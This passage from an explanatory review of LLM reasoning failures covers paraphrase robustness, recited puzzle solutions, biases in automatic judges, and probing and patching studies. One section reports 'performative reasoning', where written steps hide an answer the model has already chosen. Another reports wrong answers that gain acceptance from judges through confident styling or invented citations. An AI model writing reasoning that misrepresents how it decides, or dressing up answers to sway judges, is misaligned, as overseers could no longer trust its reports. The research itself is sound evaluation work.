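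Another limitation is that Romanou and colleagues asked each wording only once. If a model sometimes gets question B right and sometimes wrong when nothing changes, a single run per wording can produce exactly the pattern in the table, and the calculation will attribute chance variation to the wording. They acknowledge this and treat the prompt part as an upper limit. Running each wording ten times would show whether wording or chance is responsible. Wording would be responsible if the model were right ten times on wordings 1 and 3 and never on the others, but not if it were right about five times on each. The problem is probably smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran with random sampling turned down to a minimum.

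### Typos, padding and paraphrases

These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.49 | 9.32 | 8.50 | 9.42 |
| Padding | 1.87 | 0.77 | 16.47 | 21.61 |
| Added context | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
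| Average | 2.58 | 5.13 | 6.63 | 11.45 |

Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group, so 2.58 and 5.13 are averages of worst cases. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.87 points when the padding was quotation marks but gained 1.46 with spaces and 1.00 with line breaks, so padding did not lower its score overall. Its average loss over the six word-level changes was about 3.2 points, half the figure in the table. Choosing the worst of several noisy results also makes the drops look larger than they are.

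By default, each word had a 50% chance of being misspelled, a far higher rate than most users produce. Given that rate, Claude's loss of 4.28 points is fairly small. GPT-5 lost 9.32 points, but it ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues say that its results are therefore a lower limit on what it can do. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its loss from the worst word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points on the questions in that comparison.

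Some of the drops are hard to attribute to either kind of failure. Adding five quotation marks to each end of a question doesn't make it harder, yet Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The evaluation counted an answer only if the model put it in a specified format, so some of the loss may come from formatting errors rather than wrong answers.

Stylistic replication is clearest in code. When Romanou and colleagues made word-level changes to programming tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8% because the model copied the damaged text into its programs. One program had the right logic but couldn't run because the words "number" and "int" had spaces in the middle. This is the same failure as copying a bug from the surrounding code.

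Results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, are more doubtful. Padding cut Qwen-32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%, but 65% is already low for this benchmark, so the set-up itself may have lowered the score. The newest commercial models Romanou and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, so the drops may differ in size for the models of late 2026.

### Reading the two tests together

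Neither paired questions nor rewording is enough alone. For example, a model might be given the car-wash question and its gift-card version, each in four wordings. If it says "drive" to all eight prompts, its answers are perfectly stable under rewording, and Brittlebench's method would attribute all of its variance to the items, as though gift-card questions were hard. Its selectivity of 0 shows that it says "drive" out of habit. If it says "drive" for two wordings of each version, its selectivity is also 0, but rewording shows that its answers are unstable.

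Both tests also work better with several runs of each prompt. The table assumes repeated runs, and its last column lists what would still be uncertain even with them.

| Result | Likely explanation | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with the key fact and survives rewording | Neither failure on this question | The model may remember both versions, or reach the right answer by a bad argument |
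| The famous or cautious answer to both versions, in every wording | Stylistic replication | Whether the model recalled a particular question or has a general habit of caution |
| The everyday answer, such as "walk", to both versions | Stylistic replication of ordinary advice, with a missing step | Whether the model lacks the relevant fact or has it and doesn't use it |
| The wrong answer to both versions, with the two answers reversed | Reasoning error | Whether the model misread the question or went wrong later |
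| Correct in the familiar wording and wrong in others | Reliance on wording, and replication if the wrong answer fits another known question | Whether the model misread damaged text, or answered in a format the grader rejected |
| Correct in some runs of one wording and wrong in others | Unreliable working, which usually means reasoning errors | Which step fails, and whether a stock answer sometimes wins |
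| Typos or stray spaces from the prompt appear in the answer | Stylistic replication | Little, if the logic of the answer is otherwise sound |

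## Telling the failures apart from the written steps and the model's internals

Researchers read a model's written steps or measure what happens inside the network to find out which step went wrong, and whether a model that answered "walk" lacked the key fact or had it but didn't use it. Tests with paired and reworded questions can't show this because they only compare final answers.

### Labelling the steps

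*PHANTOM RECALL* is a benchmark of 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants, most with a changed answer. On the variants, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 30%. To see where solutions break, the benchmark's creators label every step. An annotator treats each sentence as a step and splits it into a premise, which the sentence takes as given, and a conclusion, which it infers. The step then receives one of five labels:

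| Label | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong |
| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right, by luck |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or an earlier result | None |

One puzzle has three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along an edge, and the question is how likely any two are to collide. The ants can choose their directions in 2³ = 8 ways. They avoid a collision only if all go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8, so the answer is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. In the variant, all the ants walk clockwise, so the answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4 for the variant.

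The table labels that recited solution next to a miscalculated solution to the original puzzle, which is constructed for comparison.

| Step | Recited, on the variant | Miscalculated, on the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each ant picks one of two directions, so there are 8 patterns. **Compounded failure** | Each ant picks one of two directions, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 patterns. **Deductive failure** |
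| 2 | The ants avoid a collision only if all go the same way. **Sound** | The same. **Sound** |
| 3 | That is 2 patterns of 8, a chance of 1/4. **Compounded failure** | That is 2 patterns of 6, a chance of 1/3. **Compounded failure** |
| 4 | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. **Compounded failure** | 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. **Compounded failure** |

The two solutions differ only in their first label. The recited solution starts from a premise that contradicts the question, while the miscalculated one starts from the right premise but multiplies where it should raise to a power. The later failures in both follow from earlier errors, and a finer set of labels marks them as "cascading errors".

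These labels can't identify recitation by themselves, because a model that misread the clue would also start with a compounded failure. The ants answer looks recited because it matches the famous solution line by line, and none of the labels records such a match. *PHANTOM RECALL* reports that recall of old solutions dominates the errors, but its step labels can't establish that unless an evaluator also compares the steps with the original solution, as Jang and colleagues did for altered puzzles.

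The written steps can still show something that the answer doesn't. One of the three models wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the change but did not use it. The variant's wording is odd enough that a person might also suspect a mistake.

### What 71% agreement permits

Annotators and an automatic labeller based on GPT-4o both worked on 50 solutions from five small open models. These are the shares of steps under each label:

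| Label | Share of steps, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Logically sound step | 46% to 51% |
| Deductive or compounded failure | 25% to 35% together |
| Fortuitous correctness | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | 17% to 19% |

The share of sound steps barely differs between models, although Qwen solved 74 of the 149 variants and Mistral only 33. It is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model succeeds, at least in a sample this small. One wrong premise can spoil an answer even if every other step is sound.

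GPT-4o, the automatic labeller, agreed with people on 71% of labels, while pairs of people agreed with each other on about 91%. Two labellers who assigned labels at random, using each label about as often as these labellers did, would agree about 32% of the time. GPT-4o therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance, and people achieved about 86%.

Agreement with a person on 71% of steps is good enough to estimate roughly how common failures are across many solutions, such as whether they make up a quarter or half of the steps. It is too low for comparing models whose failure rates differ by a few percentage points, or for diagnosing a single answer. If the labeller's mistakes were independent, it would match a person on every step of a five-step solution only 18% of the time (0.71⁵).

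Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Annotators mark a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise as a compounded failure, while the automatic labeller is prompted to judge whether the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. By that test, "1 − 1/4 = 3/4" has a wrong premise and a right conclusion, so it counts as fortuitous correctness. If the labeller followed the prompt literally, it would give that label to every correct calculation from an earlier mistake.

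### Judges and polished writing

Automatic judges may also respond to how a solution is written. A recited solution is often fluent and well organised because it copies a polished answer to another question, so a judge that rewards polish would tend to miss the recitation.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this by showing judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question. They dressed up the wrong answer with confident wording, professional formatting or invented citations, and left the right answer plain or made it sound hesitant. These are the shares of 500 pairs in which each judge chose the right answer:

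| Judge | Confident wording | Professional formatting | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% |

Tone and layout rarely fooled these judges, though invented citations reduced Gemma 4's accuracy to about chance. The table has no scores for the same answers without the added styling, so it can't show how much of each loss the style caused. But the confidence and citation tests use the same questions, so the citations probably caused the large gap between their scores. Adding a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt raised Claude's score on the citation test to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%.

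*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a much stronger effect of layout when two answers had identical content. Four of its five judges strongly preferred the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The two results are compatible because layout seems to decide the verdict mainly when the judge finds no difference in substance. A judge that fails to notice that a recited solution doesn't fit the problem is in the same position.

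Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can make a weak model worse at judging it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge 500 answers to factual questions, first without and then with the reasoning that led to them. Of these answers, 23.2% were correct.

| Judge | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
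| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The stronger judges used the reasoning to find mistakes, though Claude became too strict and rejected about 44% of the correct answers. Qwen3-8B had also written the answers, so it may have been prone to the same mistakes it was judging, but Llama showed the same pattern. When the reasoning came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more wrong answers. A recited solution is likely to mislead judges in a similar way, since its reasoning is usually valid for the original question.

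Judges that score individual steps have the same weakness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that models trained to do this often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is that even the failed solutions in their training data contain many correct steps before the first serious error.

*C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in solutions and examined how o4-mini judged them. When o4-mini missed an altered step, it tended to say that the step "directly follows". It missed more steps made of procedural language, such as "let" or "substitute", and caught more that contained fractions, roots or other concrete mathematics. The key sentence in the ants solution, which treats each ant as flipping a coin, contains almost no mathematics to check, so a judge like o4-mini would probably accept it.

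### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Even perfect labels describe only the text, which may not show how the model reached its answer. The letter-puzzle models sometimes produced the wrong steps and the right answer, or the right steps and the wrong answer. A model may also settle on its answer before writing a solution that reads well.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how often this happens in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. They estimated the model's eventual answer at each point in its chain of thought in three ways:

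- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network, predicted which option the model would finally choose.
- The researchers cut the chain short and made the model answer at once.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the steps so far and named the answer they had settled on, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model has written steps that don't reveal the answer it will give. The researchers call this performative reasoning. They measured it by comparing how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain, where 0 means that both rose at the same rate.

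| Model | MMLU-Redux, mostly recall | GPQA Diamond, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, it was at least 90% confident at the first step and stayed that way. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on these questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

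The written steps were more reliable on the hard questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved almost together, so the text seems to have followed the model's progress. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the probe and the reader was smaller than on recall questions but still large, so difficulty alone doesn't make the steps trustworthy.

Sometimes the written steps clearly changed the answer. One question asked what a print command would output in Python 3. The probe first predicted the familiar answer, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. After the model wrote about the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

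The probe can't distinguish a pointless step from a useful check. A model that makes a good first guess, tests it and confirms it would produce the same flat line as one that writes steps that don't affect its answer. Still, judging by these results, step labels are probably least reliable for stylistic replication and most reliable for errors in long calculations, because a famous riddle resembles a recall question more than a hard science problem.

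Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested which individual steps mattered. From each step of a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. If V is that share before a step and Q is the share after it, the step's effect is

A = Q − V

A step counted as consequential if it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points, with 95% probability. In one geometry solution, two sentences began by suggesting there was a mistake. The first had no effect, but the second identified a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. In the solutions of Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

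Judges that read only the text were mostly unable to find these steps. The best ready-made judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. A judge trained for the task reached roughly half of the maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with right ones.

In Qwen3-1.7B's wrong solutions with thinking off, the steps that most often mattered were the ones that stated the final answer. The model often seems to have produced its wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. An annotator who blames the first faulty sentence may then be blaming the wrong one.

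A step can have no effect by this measure and still be necessary. If the model writes the same calculation in all 50 attempts, the share is already high before the step and doesn't change. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method takes a lot of computation, but it needs no access to the network's internals.

### Where a reworded question goes off course

Researchers study a network's internals by comparing how it processes two similar inputs. A language model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state determines the next token.

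*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) paired 677 GSM8K problems with a harmless rewording of each. About half changed the names, and the others changed how a number was written, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a pair in which the model solved the original and failed the rewording.

| Model | Flips, names | Flips, numbers | Flips, all | First divergence, flipped pairs | First divergence, other pairs |
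|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | Layer 9.1 | Layer 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | Layer 13.0 | Layer 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | Layer 17.2 | Layer 19.5 |

These rates are surprisingly high. A flip requires a wrong answer to the reworded problem, so Mistral-7B solved at most 37% of the problems with rewritten numbers. Answer formatting might explain part of this. The prompt told the models to put the answer after a fixed marker, and a model given "5 dollars" may write "18 dollars" there, which a strict grader could reject. This is a guess, but it would fit the much smaller effect of changing names. The rates also leave out problems that a model got wrong at first but right after rewording, so they overstate the net loss.

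The last two columns come from the logit lens, which treats the hidden state at each layer as the final one and reads off the token the model would choose. The first divergence is the earliest layer at which the original and the rewording lead to different tokens. Flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier on average than unflipped pairs, but the two groups overlap heavily. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, choosing the earlier divergence would identify the flip only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

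Han and colleagues used activation patching to find out whether the error arises in one place. They ran the model on the reworded problem, replaced the hidden states of the changed words at one layer with those from the original problem, and checked whether the right answer returned. They tried every layer on 60 flips per model. Patching restored the right answer for 43 flips in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

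They conclude that the fault is local in Llama-3-8B and spread across many layers in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The zero rescue rate for Qwen2.5-7B is doubtful, because replacing the changed words at the earliest layers nearly restores the original wording, which should rescue many answers in any model. Some rewordings change the number of tokens, so the patch may not have lined up with the words it was meant to replace. Attempts to repair the models modestly support the distinction between local and spread-out faults, since the best method recovered 12.2% of the flips in Llama-3-8B, 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 5.2% in Mistral-7B.

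This evidence doesn't distinguish a fact the model never encoded from one it encoded but overrode. The two wordings contain the same facts, and the logit lens shows which token the model favours, not whether it has encoded that something costs $5. An early divergence might mean that the model encoded the price badly, or that it encoded the price well and began a different calculation.

### Whether the neglected fact is inside the model

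The car-wash question is better suited to this problem because the model fails by neglecting one fact, that the car has to be at the car wash. If the model never inferred this, its hidden states should be much the same whether the user wants to wash the car or buy a gift card. If it did infer this but still recommended walking because the distance is short, the hidden states should differ even when the answer is wrong.

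Li and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* with two open-weight models and 100 scenarios. They trained a probe to predict whether the hidden requirement applied, using the model's hidden state at the end of each prompt, and tested it only on scenarios left out of training. At its best layer, the probe was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B.

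The models must therefore represent some difference between the two versions. This is evidence against the idea that a small edit leaves the internal representation almost unchanged, at least for these prompts. But the probe learned to separate the two kinds of prompt, and it may have relied on wording that the edited versions tend to share. The scenarios come from HOB, whose paired versions often differed in more than the key fact. Training a second classifier on only the words of the prompts would show how well wording alone distinguishes the two versions.

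If we accept the probe, we can calculate at least how often a model failed despite having the information. Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer in about 24% of its attempts when the requirement applied, equivalent to failing 24 of the 100 scenarios every time. The probe misread only 11 of the 200 prompts, so even if all 11 were among the failures, more than half of the failures happened on prompts that it read correctly. GPT-OSS-20B also failed about 24% of the time, but the probe misread 24 prompts for that model, so every failure could have been on a misread prompt.

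Li and colleagues then used patching to test whether the information affects the answer. They ran a version of each prompt that stated the requirement openly and copied its final hidden state, at one layer, into the run on the original prompt. They measured the effect as

gap = log p(right answer) − log p(tempting answer)

For Qwen3-14B, the average gap rose from 1.40 to 7.78, raising the odds of the right answer from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. On prompts without the requirement, such as the gift card one, the gap only fell from 1.66 to 0.82. If the copied state had carried only the answer "drive", it should have pushed the model strongly towards driving on those prompts too. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap on the original prompts hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.42.

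They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to route the fact to the decision. The result for Qwen3-14B doesn't quite show that, because the copied state came from a prompt that revealed the fact. The patch shows that the model can use the fact once it has it, but a model that had never worked out the fact would respond to the patch in the same way.

Li and colleagues use GPT-OSS-20B as their main example of a model that represents a fact but doesn't use it. The arithmetic on the probe's errors already weakens that example. The failed patch adds little support, because stating the requirement in words raised the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%. The fact can evidently affect the decision, but not through one hidden state at one layer alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching several layers might work. In a separate test of thinking budgets, their paper also reports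 an impossible accuracy of −0.02, so its other figures need some care.

The evidence that the models encoded the relevant fact but overrode it is therefore moderate for Qwen3-14B and weak for GPT-OSS-20B. A better test would train the probe on ordinary sentences that do or don't imply that an object must be present, then compare its readings on the car-wash prompts that a model got right with those that it got wrong. Equally strong readings in both groups would mean that the model encoded the fact but didn't use it when it answered wrongly. Weak readings on the wrong answers would mean that it never inferred the fact.
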